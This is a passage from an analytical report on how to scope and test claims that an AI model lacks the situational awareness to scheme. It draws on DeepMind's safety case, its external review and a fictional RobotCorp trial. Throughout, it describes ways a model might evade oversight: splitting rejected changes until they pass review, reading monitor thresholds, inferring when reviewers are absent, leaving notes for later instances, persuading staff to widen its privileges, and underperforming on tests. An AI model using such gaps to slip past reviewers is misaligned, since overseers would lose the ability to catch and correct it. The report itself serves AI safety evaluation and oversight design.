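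An agent might also succeed by trial and error. Barrett and colleagues record, as an open defeater of moderate severity, that an agent could work through configurations by brute force without understanding them. They also warn that human intuitions about understanding may not apply at machine scale. Suppose the bank's assistant has a change rejected and tries hundreds of small variations until it splits the change into five parts and all five pass. It would then have got around the review, perhaps without any concept of a reviewer.

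This probably does not count as scheming under Balesni and colleagues' definition, because the assistant neither concealed an aim nor followed a plan. As with the access objection, a claim about scheming still holds, but a claim about severe harm may not. The case could be harder to classify if the assistant saves the successful method in its memory and a later instance uses it on purpose.

Balesni and colleagues expect that AI systems will usually be unable to improve their attacks by trial and error, because failed attempts are likely to get them caught. They make an exception for safeguards that respond to a suspicious action by temporarily replacing the agent with a weaker model without alerting anyone, since many attempts could then go unseen. Whether brute force works at the bank therefore depends on whether anyone investigates the first few hundred rejected changes. A developer who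 counts on someone doing so is relying on the bank's oversight and is no longer making a pure inability argument.

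## Which prompts, documents and tools should the claim cover?

A scoped claim is of little use unless a reviewer can take the record of one session with the model and tell whether the claim covers it. For that, the reviewer needs a description of everything around the model that can put information in its context. The eleven components listed in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* are a good starting point. They fall into four layers:

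- Human governance: the person or team that sets the task, and the reviewer who approves the work or steps in.
- Orchestration: the scaffold, the assembly of prompts and context, and the memory.
- Inference: the language model.
- Control and execution: access control, the gateway through which the model calls tools, safety monitors, logging, and incident response.

Almost every component other than the language model can add text to the model's context. The person who sets the task may mention who will check it. A reviewer's comments come back to the model when it has to revise a change. Access control produces error messages, and a model that can open the log files can see what the company records. A system description should therefore also mark which components may contain information about the deployment. DeepMind tested only the language model, which the external reviewers find understandable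 because a base model without stealth or awareness might seem unable to scheme anywhere.

Barrett and colleagues want the description to state what is inside the system, what belongs to its environment, what is out of scope, and how the system can change while the claim applies. In their example of a fictional robotics company, the configured coding agent is part of the system and the internet is part of its environment. This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but information easily crosses that boundary. When the agent opens a web page, for example, the page's contents enter the model's context.

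### From a configuration to a session

A configuration leaves open what the model will actually read. If an assistant can search a wiki, one engineer's request may bring up a style guide and another's the schedule for checking logs. Let K(d) be the set of all contexts that configuration d can produce. Model m then has enough awareness to scheme in d if at least one context in K(d) makes it aware enough. Written out in full, the scoped claim is:

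For every d in C and every k in K(d), model m is not aware enough to scheme when its context is k.

K(d) is usually far too large to test completely. If retrieval picks five passages from an index of 10,000 for each request, there are about 8 × 10^17 possible selections, before counting what an engineer might type. So the developer has to restrict what can enter the context, and the reviewer needs a record of what did enter it in a given session.

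*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for systems of AI agents, includes a record of this kind. The record gives each context an identifier and lists its sources, anything removed from them, when the context expires and its length limit. If an agent retries a step with different evidence or memory, the software should issue a new identifier. The published example lists three sources: a case record, a policy snapshot and an incident timeline. The last two might well describe how people oversee the agent, but a reviewer could not tell from their names. To support a claim about awareness, the record should also keep the passages from each source that were included in the context.

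### System prompts

In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole AI system, including its system prompts and retrieval databases, because these strongly influence what it can do. Their example is a model that has no skill at cyberattacks until someone puts the documentation for an attack tool in its system prompt. A system prompt can also give a model facts about oversight, which take up much less room than tool documentation.

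How well a reviewer can check a prompt depends on who writes it and when. Fixed text is the easiest to check. The developer stores the exact wording with its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and the software writes the hash into every session record. Someone still has to read the text for facts about oversight, including any text the scaffold adds. If the scaffold describes a tool as running commands "in a monitored sandbox", the model learns about the monitoring even if the rest of the prompt doesn't mention it.

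A prompt template is fixed text with blanks that the software fills in for each session, such as the date, the engineer's name and a summary of the project. A model that knows when reviewers work can use the date to tell whether anyone is on duty. Blanks that accept free text, such as the summary, are a bigger problem because they could contain anything, so the claim should treat each completed prompt as a new one. The developer should record which values each blank can take and store the completed prompt for every session.

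When customers write the system prompt, the developer cannot read it in advance. The developer can exclude these deployments from the claim, require the customers to meet its conditions, or assume that the prompt describes the oversight in full. If the developer assumes full disclosure, the claim has to rest on the model's inability to use what it reads.

### Retrieval sources

A reviewer needs to know whether a retrieval source holds documents on oversight, on evaluations, or on the model itself, so "the internal wiki" is not an adequate description. A model can learn from oversight documents who checks its work and when. Documents on evaluations may show what the company's tests look like, and so how ordinary work differs from them. Documents about the model may give its version, its known weaknesses and the date the company plans to retrain or replace it.

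A code repository can contain more precise information than a wiki, even though it may seem safer. The external reviewers describe how an internally deployed model could help maintain monitoring pipelines, access control and the software that runs safety evaluations. A model that retrieves passages from that code can read the exact threshold at which a monitor raises an alarm, a detail few people would write in a wiki.

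For each source, the developer should record:

- which repositories, folders or sites it includes, and the version or date of the copy in use;
- what a search for the three subjects found, and what the developer removed as a result;
- which passages the model received in each session.

The claim should give the date of the documents it covers, because employees edit the wiki every day. If the assistant retrieves pages from the live wiki, a search of those pages may be out of date by the next morning. A weekly copy gives the reviewer a fixed set of pages to check, but the assistant will sometimes work from old ones.

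The developer also has to keep the safety case out of the index, because it describes the oversight and its scope statement lists the subjects that the developer wants to keep from the model. The external reviewers recommend publishing as much of a case as possible while sharing some details, such as how the monitors work, only with trusted reviewers. Their reasons are security and commercial secrecy, but the same division also helps keep those details from a model with web search, which can read whatever the company publishes.

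### Tools and permissions

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, recommends analysing what an agent can do instead of listing its tools. One of its examples is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that lets an agent both submit code and read pull requests, which are proposed changes and the discussion of them. Reading pull requests matters more for situational awareness, although someone worried about damage would look first at the agent's ability to submit code. From a year of pull requests, a model could learn who reviews which files, how long they take, what they object to and what they let through.

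The developer should record each operation a tool offers and what it returns, including error messages. A model learns little from "Permission denied", but it learns from "blocked by security policy, incident reported" that someone receives reports. A shell, which lets the model type commands into a computer, has too many operations to list. The model may be able to use it to see which programs are running, including the monitor, and every file its account can open. The scope statement should therefore describe what that account can access, not just say that the model has a shell.

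*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates affordances, the resources and opportunities for action in a system's environment, from permissions, the authorisations to use them. For example, a repository is an affordance, and the right to change it is a permission. The playbook recommends limiting both to what the task strictly needs. It focuses on these external factors because researchers disagree about which capabilities lead to loss of control, and at what level, whereas a company can inspect and restrict access today. A scope statement has the same practical advantage, since a reviewer can check an account's rights without needing a way to measure awareness.

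Read permissions deserve as much attention as write permissions. If the model's account can read the audit logs, the model may learn exactly which of its actions the company records, even if the account can't change anything and so looks safe to an administrator. The developer should record what the account can read, what it can change, and who can extend its rights.

### Memory

In the draft case by Barrett and colleagues, a change to the model version, scaffold or permissions prompts new tests, but a change to the agent's memory does not. Elsewhere in the study, the person playing the decision-maker worries that the agent could become more capable as it accumulates context and grows familiar with the code and its reviewers. Nobody would repeat the tests if this happened, because the model version, scaffold and permissions would all stay the same.

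"Memory on" therefore covers many different states, since the memory is empty on the first day and may hold hundreds of notes three months later. The developer should record who can write to the memory, which instances can read it, how much it holds and how long it keeps a note, and should save its contents at the start of each session. Deleting each note after 30 days may not remove the information in it, because the model may copy the note into a new one before it expires. Erasing the whole memory every 30 days sets a firmer limit.

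Switching memory off may not stop information from passing between sessions. Any place that the model can write to and a later instance can read from works as memory, such as a code comment, a ticket or a wiki page. To find out what one session can pass to another, a reviewer has to compare the places the model can write to with the sources it reads from.

### Users and other agents

Users reveal facts about oversight during ordinary work. An engineer might paste in an incident report and ask for a summary, or complain that the security team takes days to read its alerts. The external reviewers also mention employees who misunderstand what an agent can access or what the monitoring covers. The scope statement should name the teams that may use the model, and the session record should include everything they type.

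The kind of work matters as well as the team. *The Loss of Control Playbook* defines a deployment context by both its environment and its use case, and contrasts an AI system that transliterates archived military documents with one that helps select targets. The use case also affects how much an assistant can learn about its oversight. An engineer who asks for tests of a calendar function reveals almost nothing about oversight, but if the same engineer asks the assistant to repair the alerting system, the assistant has to read that system's code.

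Barrett and colleagues tried to restrict how the safety and cybersecurity teams used their agent, but they noted that forbidden use might go undetected and recorded this as an open defeater. A rule in a staff handbook would have the same weakness, which the developer can reduce by tying access to user accounts. The person using the model should also be unable to extend its permissions, because the external reviewers consider the possibility that a model could persuade an employee to grant it privileges or relax a safeguard.

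Another agent can pass on whatever it has read. If an assistant without wiki access takes instructions from an agent that has it, the assistant's possible contexts include anything in the wiki that the other agent might repeat. The simplest rule is to treat each agent as having the sources of every agent that can send it messages. Agents can also communicate through shared resources such as a common folder, even without a messaging system. The developer should record how many instances run, which agents can send each other text, and which shared locations they can write to.

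### Three ways to write the scope

A developer can define C as a list of approved configurations. A reviewer can then easily check whether a session's settings appear on the list. But the list grows quickly, because the number of configurations is the product of the number of options for each setting. Ten on/off settings give 1,024 configurations. A list also cannot cover prompts that nobody has written yet. An entry such as "repository plus wiki" stays the same when people edit the wiki, so a configuration can remain on the list after K(d) has changed.

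Another approach is to set an upper limit on each item, for example at most the wiki, a shell without network access and 30 days of memory. The claim then covers any configuration d within those limits. This is sound if the configuration at the limit, d*, can produce every context that d can, meaning that K(d) is a subset of K(d*). A claim that holds for d* then also holds for d.

A deployment with fewer features can still give the model information that it could not get in a deployment at the claim's limit. If the company removes one team's shell access, for example, the scaffold may add a line to the prompt explaining that the security department has disabled it, which tells the model something about oversight. Many items also have no natural order, since one sentence in a short prompt may reveal more than fifty pages of documentation.

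Limits also fail if the developer tests each item separately. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) points out that two capabilities can together produce a third that neither gives alone, and that a diagram showing only what each provides alone cannot represent this. Information combines in the same way. The wiki might list which engineer checks the assistant's changes this week, and a shell command might show who is logged in. A model with both can work out that the checker is away, though neither source reveals it alone. The developer therefore has to test the items together. Even then, the tests may understate the model's awareness in smaller configurations, because it might overlook a crucial line among hundreds of pages but notice it in a short prompt.

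Exclusions describe the content that must be absent, such as "no documents describing monitoring". They come closest to what the claim depends on, and they still apply when someone adds a new source. But it is hard to decide what they cover. A guide to the monitoring system clearly describes monitoring. So does a configuration file that sends copies of all commands to another server, even if the word doesn't appear in it, and so might an apology in a project diary for a change that "got stuck in Friday's check". A keyword filter would miss the last two. Removing text can also leave traces. A page with a gap under the heading "How we review agent changes" still shows that such reviews take place.

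None of the three methods works for open web search. A list can include the entry "web search", but the entry then covers everything that anyone has published or will publish. There is no upper limit to set, and nobody can check that the web contains no description of the company's monitoring. The developer can replace open search with a saved collection of pages, or with a short list of permitted sites whose contents someone reviews. Otherwise it is safer to assume that the model will find whatever is public. Barrett and colleagues go further in the part of their case that relies on code oversight, where they assume that the adversary has read the code, its history and the entire review process. A control argument can still hold under that assumption, but an inability argument that makes it can no longer appeal to the model's ignorance.

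A scoped claim can also fail if the model gains affordances that nobody granted it, which is the danger Balesni and colleagues describe in their footnote. The footnote cites Sharkey and colleagues, who distinguish a system's contextual capabilities, which it can exercise now with what it has, from its reachable capabilities, which also include what it could do with affordances it can obtain from its current situation. In their example, a model cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, so addition is a reachable capability but not a contextual one, because the model can find an online calculator.

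Scope statements usually list the access the deployer has granted, but the claim has to hold for everything the model can reach. An agent with a shell might find a forgotten password in the repository and use it to open a wiki that the scope excludes, even though every official setting was correct. Network rules and access control can block many such routes if the agent cannot alter them. The developer should look for the remaining routes before setting the scope, and the session record should show whether the model used one.

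The three methods work best together. A list suits items with a few fixed options, such as prompts and tool sets. Limits suit quantities such as the age of the memory, and exclusions suit the contents of documents.

### A coding assistant with 48 configurations

Suppose an AI company lets its engineers use its newest model as a coding assistant. The assistant has four system prompts, for explaining code, writing tests, reviewing changes and fixing bugs. Retrieval can be off, cover the code repository, or cover both the repository and the internal wiki. One tool set lets the assistant read and edit only the file that the engineer has open. The other adds a shell, which runs commands in a sandbox that holds a copy of the repository. Memory can be on or off. Together, these options give 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 configurations.

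The company wants to claim that the assistant lacks the situational awareness to scheme in all 48. Its scope statement might look like this:

| Item | What the claim covers | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Model and scaffold | One version of each | Version numbers |
| System prompt | Four fixed texts, including tool descriptions | Hash of the full prompt |
| Retrieval | None, repository, or repository plus a weekly copy of the wiki; nothing on monitoring, evaluations or the model | Version of each source; passages fetched |
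| Tools | File editor, or file editor plus a shell in a sandbox without network access | Commands and their outputs |
| Memory | Off, or on for one project and erased every 30 days | Contents at the start of the session |
| Permissions | Read product code and propose changes; no access to logs or monitoring settings | Rights of the assistant's account |
| Users | Product engineers, who do not paste in documents about oversight | User's account; full transcript |
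| Other agents | No messages from them | Source of each message |

Anything that the middle column does not mention is outside the claim, including web search.

The prompt for fixing bugs states that a person must approve every change before it goes into the product, because the assistant needs to know when to stop and wait. Twelve of the 48 configurations use this prompt. They are still in scope, because the exclusion in the table applies to retrieved documents, not to prompts, and the company knows exactly what the prompt reveals. But the claim has to hold for a model that has been told a person must approve its changes.

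The 48 configurations are also less distinct than they look. Eight combine "no retrieval" with a shell, which the assistant can use to search the sandbox's copy of the repository. Of the 24 configurations with memory off, 20 let the assistant search the repository, where it may find a comment left by an earlier instance. Only the other four start the assistant with just its prompt, the open file and what the engineer types.

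If the company finds that it cannot support the claim for the wiki, it can drop the configurations that include the wiki and keep the other 32. Dropping those with memory as well would leave 16. The rest of the statement could stay the same, but the company would have to stop relying on the claim for engineers who still use those features.

A reviewer can now decide whether a session is inside the claim. In one session, an engineer uses the prompt for writing tests with the repository, no shell and no memory. The hash matches, and the five passages the assistant received are all product code, so the session is inside the claim. In another, the settings are identical, but the engineer pastes in the security team's guide to investigating suspicious commits and asks for a script to automate those investigations. That session is outside the claim, even though its configuration is one of the 48.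 In a third, the assistant searches the wiki, but the software saves only the page titles and not the passages. The reviewer cannot tell what the assistant read, so the company should treat the session as outside the claim.

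## Can a customer rely on a claim made for the developer's own deployment?

Most companies that use a frontier model get it from a developer and run it in a setting the developer never sees. In other industries, a safety-critical part often comes with a component safety case, which covers only that part and which the buyer can build into the safety case for the finished product. Barrett and colleagues investigated whether DeepMind's scheming inability case could serve as a component case for RobotCorp, their fictional robotics company.

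RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people, for example in car factories. Its chief executive wants to use a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5 to make software development faster and cheaper. The company already has a safety case for code that people write, so its safety team only has to consider the risks the agent adds, which are scheming and new kinds of mistakes. As usual, the risk of injury to staff at RobotCorp and its customers must be very low, and losses from failures in the agent's code must stay below $10 million.

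Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy worked on the trial for 12 weeks. They played two roles. The domain expert writes the safety case and its supporting analyses, and the decision-maker has to act on these documents and show that they understand them. The main purpose was to test a method for checking that understanding. Nobody ran an agent, and most of the evidence in the draft case is marked as still to be gathered. The trial therefore gives evidence about the problems a careful customer would meet in reusing DeepMind's argument, but not about how the agent would behave. Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield worked on both the trial and the external review of that argument, so the trial is not an independent check on the review.

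### Three obstacles

The team started with a broad decision, whether to deploy Gemini 2.5 for general use within RobotCorp. They found three obstacles to using DeepMind's case to support deployment.

The most basic problem is that DeepMind made its claim for internal deployment at Google, where it could make assumptions about the oversight. Whether or not the claim is true there, it does not cover RobotCorp's configuration. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind suggests that its analysis could extend to "real deployment" but does not consider how internal and external deployments differ.

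Another obstacle is the size of the harm. The external reviewers took "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion, which is 100 times RobotCorp's limit. Every loss above $1 billion is also above $10 million, so:

P(loss > $10 million) ≥ P(loss > $1 billion)

Even if DeepMind had shown that the probability on the right was zero, the one on the left could still be high. The thresholds for physical harm are just as far apart. RobotCorp considers a single death unacceptable, while the reviewers' threshold was more than 100 deaths. A robot arm that kills one worker, perhaps years after the agent wrote the faulty code, would not count as severe harm under the reviewers' definition.

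The lower threshold also weakens the argument. DeepMind's stealth requirement depends on the premise that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. RobotCorp's draft keeps this premise but replaces "severe harm" with "unacceptable harm", which makes it much harder to defend. Knight Capital's faulty software deployment cost over $460 million, which is less than $1 billion but 46 times RobotCorp's limit. The team noted as a defeater that the premise rests on an intuitive analogy, but at this threshold the accident looks like a counterexample.

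The remaining obstacle is that DeepMind's case had unresolved defeaters, some of which DeepMind had listed itself, and a customer who adopts the case also takes these on. The team's table for the draft case contains 18 defeaters. Eleven concern the inherited inability argument, and none of those is resolved. RobotCorp can do little about some of them. For instance, if Gemini deliberately underperformed in DeepMind's tests, RobotCorp could run its own tests but could not repair DeepMind's results. DeepMind could remove this obstacle by answering the defeaters, but the claim would still be about Google and severe harm.

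The team also looked for "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are not strictly true but are close enough for the decision at hand. They tested four candidates from DeepMind's argument:

- AI stealth is equivalent to human stealth.
- Oversight works as well on AI systems as on people.
- Situational awareness consists of DeepMind's three components.
- A model without stealth and awareness cannot cause unacceptable harm.

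None qualified. Three had too little evidence behind them, and the team had already replaced the other.

### A model without its overseers

Barrett and colleagues argue that DeepMind's inability case is a control case. If they are right, it relies on the people and systems that oversee the model at Google, and a customer gets the model without them.

Let s be the model's stealth, and let r(d) be the stealth it would need to cause harm under the oversight in deployment d. If stealth could be measured on a single scale, DeepMind's claim would be:

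s < r(Google)

RobotCorp needs s < r(RobotCorp). This follows from DeepMind's claim only if r(RobotCorp) is at least as large as r(Google), meaning that RobotCorp's oversight is at least as hard to evade as Google's. If one tired engineer at RobotCorp approves forty changes a day, its oversight is probably easier to evade. The model and its test scores are the same at both companies, but a low stealth score is then no longer reassuring at RobotCorp. This comparison also assumes the same harm at both companies, while RobotCorp is worried about much smaller harms too.

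RobotCorp's own prompts and code could give the model situational awareness that it lacked in DeepMind's tests. The part of DeepMind's argument about situational awareness may therefore be no easier to reuse than the rest, even though it relies less on oversight.

The team withdrew the assumption that oversight works as well on AI systems as on people. They concluded that it gave the case no protection, because it wasn't quantified and no measurement could count against it. They replaced it with a claim about RobotCorp's own oversight that has a measurable target. The work should focus on RobotCorp's oversight, because the company can test that but not Google's.

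They kept the rest of the inability argument as one of three supports for the claim about product code, alongside code oversight and physical limits on the robots. They acknowledge that relying on an argument they call flawed is somewhat incoherent, and they expect to drop the argument from a future version.

### Changing the use, the system and the decision

When the team found serious defeaters they could not answer, they stopped developing the original case and looked for a different decision they could support. They first narrowed the deployment from company-wide use to a coding agent for the product development team, partly because they were unsure how risky it would be to let safety engineers use the agent to build the company's own safety systems.

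They also redrew the boundary of the system to include the software development process, the way the organisation learns from problems, and the wider environment of the robots. The base Gemini model is now outside the boundary. RobotCorp relies on it but vouches only for its own configured instance. The larger system gives the company more ways to prevent harm. RobotCorp cannot change Gemini, but it can limit how hard a robot arm pushes, whatever force the code specifies.

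The top claim allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months. The team allocated half of this to human malice and divided the rest equally between scheming and mistakes:

1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000

A useful component case would help RobotCorp show that the risk from scheming stays within its allotted share. DeepMind's case cannot do this directly, because it gives no probability. RobotCorp's own figures are also weak, since nobody derived the 1 in 10,000 target. The team recorded this as an open defeater.

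Finally, Barrett and colleagues replaced the deployment decision with an earlier one, in which RobotCorp's head of product development would decide at a project review whether to pay for more work on safety controls and evidence. The safety case then only has to show that deployment could be justified if the company builds the controls and the evidence turns out well. They believe that companies often reframe decisions this way.

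This was a sensible response to a case that the team could not complete, but it does not answer the original question. An investment decision also requires estimating costs and benefits, and the team did not compare the cost of the controls with the expected gain in productivity. One participant worried that RobotCorp might face a long, perhaps endless, series of similar decisions if tests of AI models have fundamental limits. In that case the company would eventually have to decide about deployment while still uncertain about safety.

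### Assumptions of use

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers treat their models as components of other people's systems and supply a component safety justification with each one. The justification would state the assumptions about use on which the claim depends and what they require of the customer. It would also describe how the model can fail or be attacked, and give test results that help customers judge how capable an adversary their controls must withstand.

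Other industries already do this. Carmakers' suppliers had a similar problem with ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context* explains that they often did not know how a part would be used in the final vehicle or what it would have to work with. The standard therefore allows a "safety element out of context", which a supplier develops without a full description of the final system. According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), the supplier fills the gaps with justified assumptions and derives the part's safety requirements from them.

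The chip maker Renesas gives the example of a supplier assuming that the wider system protects messages from end to end. Suppose a part carries messages from a brake pedal to the brakes. The supplier cannot promise that no message will be corrupted, but it can assume that the brakes will detect a corrupted message and respond safely. The carmaker then has to build that check. If it doesn't, the supplier's safety claim doesn't cover the car, even though the part is the same.

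The carmaker must check the assumption. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from another chip maker, Microchip, requires the company that integrates the part to verify and fulfil every assumption of use. If an assumption does not fit the new system, Renesas calls for an impact analysis of how the mismatch affects safety.

Barrett and colleagues cite two other precedents. Under IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems, a component's supplier provides a safety manual. Under EN 50129, the European standard for railway signalling electronics, a safety case comes with "safety application conditions" that the equipment's user must meet.

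Railways also separate the safety case for a product from the safety case for its use in a particular place. BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), the British edition of EN 50129, explains that one country's railways can accept another's safety approval for a generic product or application, but that this is not aimed at any specific application. CRR, the Irish rail regulator, allows a generic product case to support an application-specific one, but only the application-specific case can support acceptance. By this standard, RobotCorp would have needed its own safety case even if DeepMind's had no flaws.

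For RobotCorp's coding agent, the assumptions behind a claim about situational awareness might look like this:

| Assumption of use | RobotCorp's duty |
|---|---|
| The agent receives no documents about who reviews its work | Search the prompts and code, and remove such documents |
| Nobody fine-tunes the model | Restrict who can change the model, and keep a record of its version |
| The agent's memory does not carry over between projects | Erase the memory, and check other places where the agent could leave notes |
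| Reviewers are as hard to evade as those at Google | Measure how well its own reviewers catch harmful changes |

RobotCorp can check the first three by inspecting its own systems, although removing every document about reviews may be impractical. It cannot check the last one unless DeepMind explains how good Google's reviewers are, and the published case does not include that explanation. If such details are confidential, the external reviewers want developers to at least say that the evidence exists and explain its role. A customer might find a measured detection rate more useful than a detailed description of Google's procedures.

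The last row also makes the claim a control claim. Publishing the assumption does not change that, but it lets RobotCorp know that it has to provide the control.

Customers also may not meet an assumption just because the developer has published it. Clymer and colleagues say that a developer should justify its deployment assumptions, including the assumption that companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service. A developer whose safety case depends on its customers' behaviour therefore needs evidence about that behaviour, such as audits or technical limits on what customers can do. RobotCorp has a safety team used to this kind of work, but many companies that buy access to a language model have no such team.

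### A component with too many uses

A brake component has a fairly narrow purpose, so its supplier can make reasonable guesses about how a carmaker will use it. But a general-purpose model might write robot software for one customer and answer patients' questions for another. Barrett and colleagues say such models have millions of downstream deployers. No developer could examine each of these uses, and many don't yet exist when the developer releases the model.

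For a claim about awareness, however, the developer does not have to list every use. It can instead state what the model may receive and do, for example that it sees one document at a time, has no tools and keeps no memory. The claim then covers any use within those limits, such as processing invoices or insurance forms, even if nobody has thought of that use yet. But like any claim limited to sparse contexts, it excludes most agents.

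The railway standard EN 50129 covers generic applications, which are classes of similar uses, as well as generic products. As a compromise, an AI developer could similarly write one case for the model and another for, say, coding agents that can read a repository but not the company's other documents. A customer such as RobotCorp would then add a case for its own agent. Customers wouldn't each have to start from nothing, and the developer would only need to cover the most common classes. But repositories differ greatly in what they reveal about oversight, so the customer would still have to inspect its own.

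The developer could also make an absolute claim, that the model cannot scheme in any deployment, and attach warnings about uses where the evidence is weaker, as medicines do. Customers in unusual or high-risk settings could then add their own arguments. This would spare customers from having to reproduce the developer's oversight. Barrett and colleagues agree that an inability case with no assumptions about oversight would be very useful as a component, but they doubt that such arguments will remain viable for the most capable models.

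Whether the claim is absolute depends on whether it still holds when a customer ignores the warnings. If it doesn't, the warnings are assumptions of use. If the warnings are only advice, the claim has to hold even for a customer who ignores them and gives the model a full description of its oversight. A developer might be able to show this for a small model that cannot plan even when it has all the relevant facts. For a coding agent that can work alone for hours, "do not use with documents about oversight" would have to be a condition of the claim, and the customer would have to show that it had met that condition.

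## How should awareness be tested with the deployment's own context?

A condition such as "no documents about oversight" is worth imposing only if those documents would change what the model can do. A developer can check this by running the same tests with and without the documents. The tests in DeepMind's safety case measured whether a model could discover a limit on its own actions and remove it, but they did not make this comparison.

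### What DeepMind's tests show

The case relies on eleven awareness tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one called "Max Tokens". The agent's settings severely limit how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) it can output at a time, but its task requires a longer answer. The agent can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing its own settings.

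According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, nine of the eleven tasks require the model to realise that it cannot finish unless it changes a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and getting information from logs. The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests. Most of the tasks run in a single session on a Linux machine where the agent can open configuration files and sometimes its own code.

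The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that current models do not reliably show these particular behaviours, but only weak support for the claim that the models lack the awareness that matters in deployment. An aware model could also fail because it gives up early, handles tools badly, or notices the limit and leaves it alone.

The reviewers didn't quantify this because any estimates would be very subjective, but invented numbers show how weak the evidence can be. Suppose a model without awareness always fails a task, and a model with awareness fails it 80% of the time for other reasons. A failure is then only 1.25 times as likely from an unaware model as from an aware one. An evaluator who starts out 50% confident that the model is unaware should be about 56% confident after one failure. Three independent failures would raise this to only 66%, and eleven would raise it to 92%.

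Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the same tests much more highly. Of the 19 studies they assessed, they considered only DeepMind's good enough for a strong judgement, which was against situational awareness. They rated it "reasonable" both for measuring the right thing and for covering all of it. The second rating is hard to defend if nine of the eleven tasks are variations on one idea. Both groups doubt that the results apply to real deployments.

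Uuk and colleagues infer that a model's failure in DeepMind's constrained environment weakens claims about its awareness in less constrained settings. This does not follow for a deployment whose documents contain the facts the model failed to discover. Their evidence also covers models only up to mid-2025, and they acknowledge that more generous scoring could reverse their conclusion about awareness.

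Newer models have done better on some of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that by February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three tasks that no earlier model had solved consistently, including Max Tokens. Google DeepMind still placed the model below its alert threshold because its results on other tasks were inconsistent. That looks lenient as a judgement about awareness, because a model that reliably finds and removes a limit on its own output can reason about its own situation. If most of the other tasks test the same ability, its failures on them probably have another cause.

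### Adding the deployment one part at a time

Google now defines situational awareness as a model's ability to "discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting". A test based on this definition gives a single score for discovery and use, even though a deployment can make discovery unnecessary.

A better test would add the deployment's own context in stages. Suppose the company using the coding assistant with 48 configurations worries that the assistant could slip a change past the person who has to approve it. The evaluators build a copy of the deployment and choose a harmless forbidden change, such as turning off a dummy usage report. They instruct the model to get this change approved by any means, because they want to measure its ability, not its inclinations. They also list the facts that would help, such as who approves changes, when that person works and which files they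 read closely. The model succeeds if it produces a workable plan that relies on these facts to get around the approval.

The evaluators then run the same tasks five times over:

1. With the model alone. Any success comes from what it learned in training.
2. With the system prompt, exactly as the software assembles it.
3. With retrieval as well, from the real index and not a tidy sample.
4. With the tools as well, under an account that has the same permissions as in the deployment.
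5. With memory as well, filled by earlier sessions.

The tasks, scoring and number of runs stay the same throughout. A model without tools can't carry out a plan, so the evaluators should score a written plan at every stage and, from the fourth stage, also score the model's actions.

Suppose the model succeeds in none of 60 runs alone, in none with the system prompt, and in nine once it has retrieval. The evaluators can look up which passages it received in those nine runs. If they all came from the wiki, the company can exclude the wiki from the claim and test the remaining 32 configurations. If the model had succeeded alone, removing documents would not make the claim true.

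The gain at each stage depends on the order in which the evaluators add the sources. If two sources are revealing only together, as the wiki and the shell may be, the whole gain will appear when they add the second one. They can find such combinations by testing every subset of the four additions, which takes 16 sets of runs instead of five.

Evaluators also need control tasks to separate a lack of awareness from poor tool use or a lack of persistence. A control for Max Tokens might require the same steps to fix another program whose output is too short because of a limit in its settings. If the model fixes the other program's settings but never its own, a lack of awareness becomes a much better explanation. If it fails both tasks, the result is almost no evidence about awareness. In the invented example above, if the controls showed that an aware model would fail only 10% of the time, one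 failure would raise the evaluator's confidence that the model lacks awareness from 50% to 91%.

Reading transcripts also helps identify runs that failed for spurious reasons. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind checked samples for 12 kinds of failure, including problems with tool calls and error messages from the test environment.

Google DeepMind's evaluation scaffold prompts the model to summarise what it has just observed and check its strategy before each tool call, and gives it up to five attempts to correct a malformed response. A deployment's scaffold may help the model less with planning but give it more information about its situation. The evaluators should test the model with both scaffolds and use the higher score.

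*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents in simulated environments, also proposes making tests more realistic in stages. Evaluators would first add uncertainty and tool failures to the simulator, then move selected scenarios to test copies of real applications with their actual tools, and finally run tests in a few monitored real workflows, with a person approving any action that could have consequences. The second stage is probably the most useful for testing awareness, because a test copy can hold the company's real documents and evaluators can still remove one to see what changes. In a live workflow, evaluators should not instruct a model to get around its reviewers, but they can ask it what it knows.

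### Knowing a fact and using it

At each stage, the evaluators should score separately whether the model knows a fact and whether it uses it. If they ask "Who reviews your changes?" before the task, they draw the model's attention to the reviewer. They can avoid this by saving the session just before the task and continuing it twice, once with the questions and once with the task. There are four possible results:

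| | The model uses the fact | The model does not use the fact |
|---|---|---|
| It states the fact when asked | The claim fails in this context | It may be unable to use the fact |
| It does not state the fact | It may have guessed, succeeded by trial and error, or withheld its answer | It may not have the fact |

The two results on the right both count as failures in an ordinary test, but they support different claims. If the model knows when the reviewer works but doesn't use that knowledge, another document about the reviewer's hours is unlikely to matter. If it doesn't know, the claim depends on keeping that information out of its context. The evaluators can check how much the missing information matters by adding one sentence that states it and repeating the task. This resembles the tests in which Balesni and colleagues give the model the facts.

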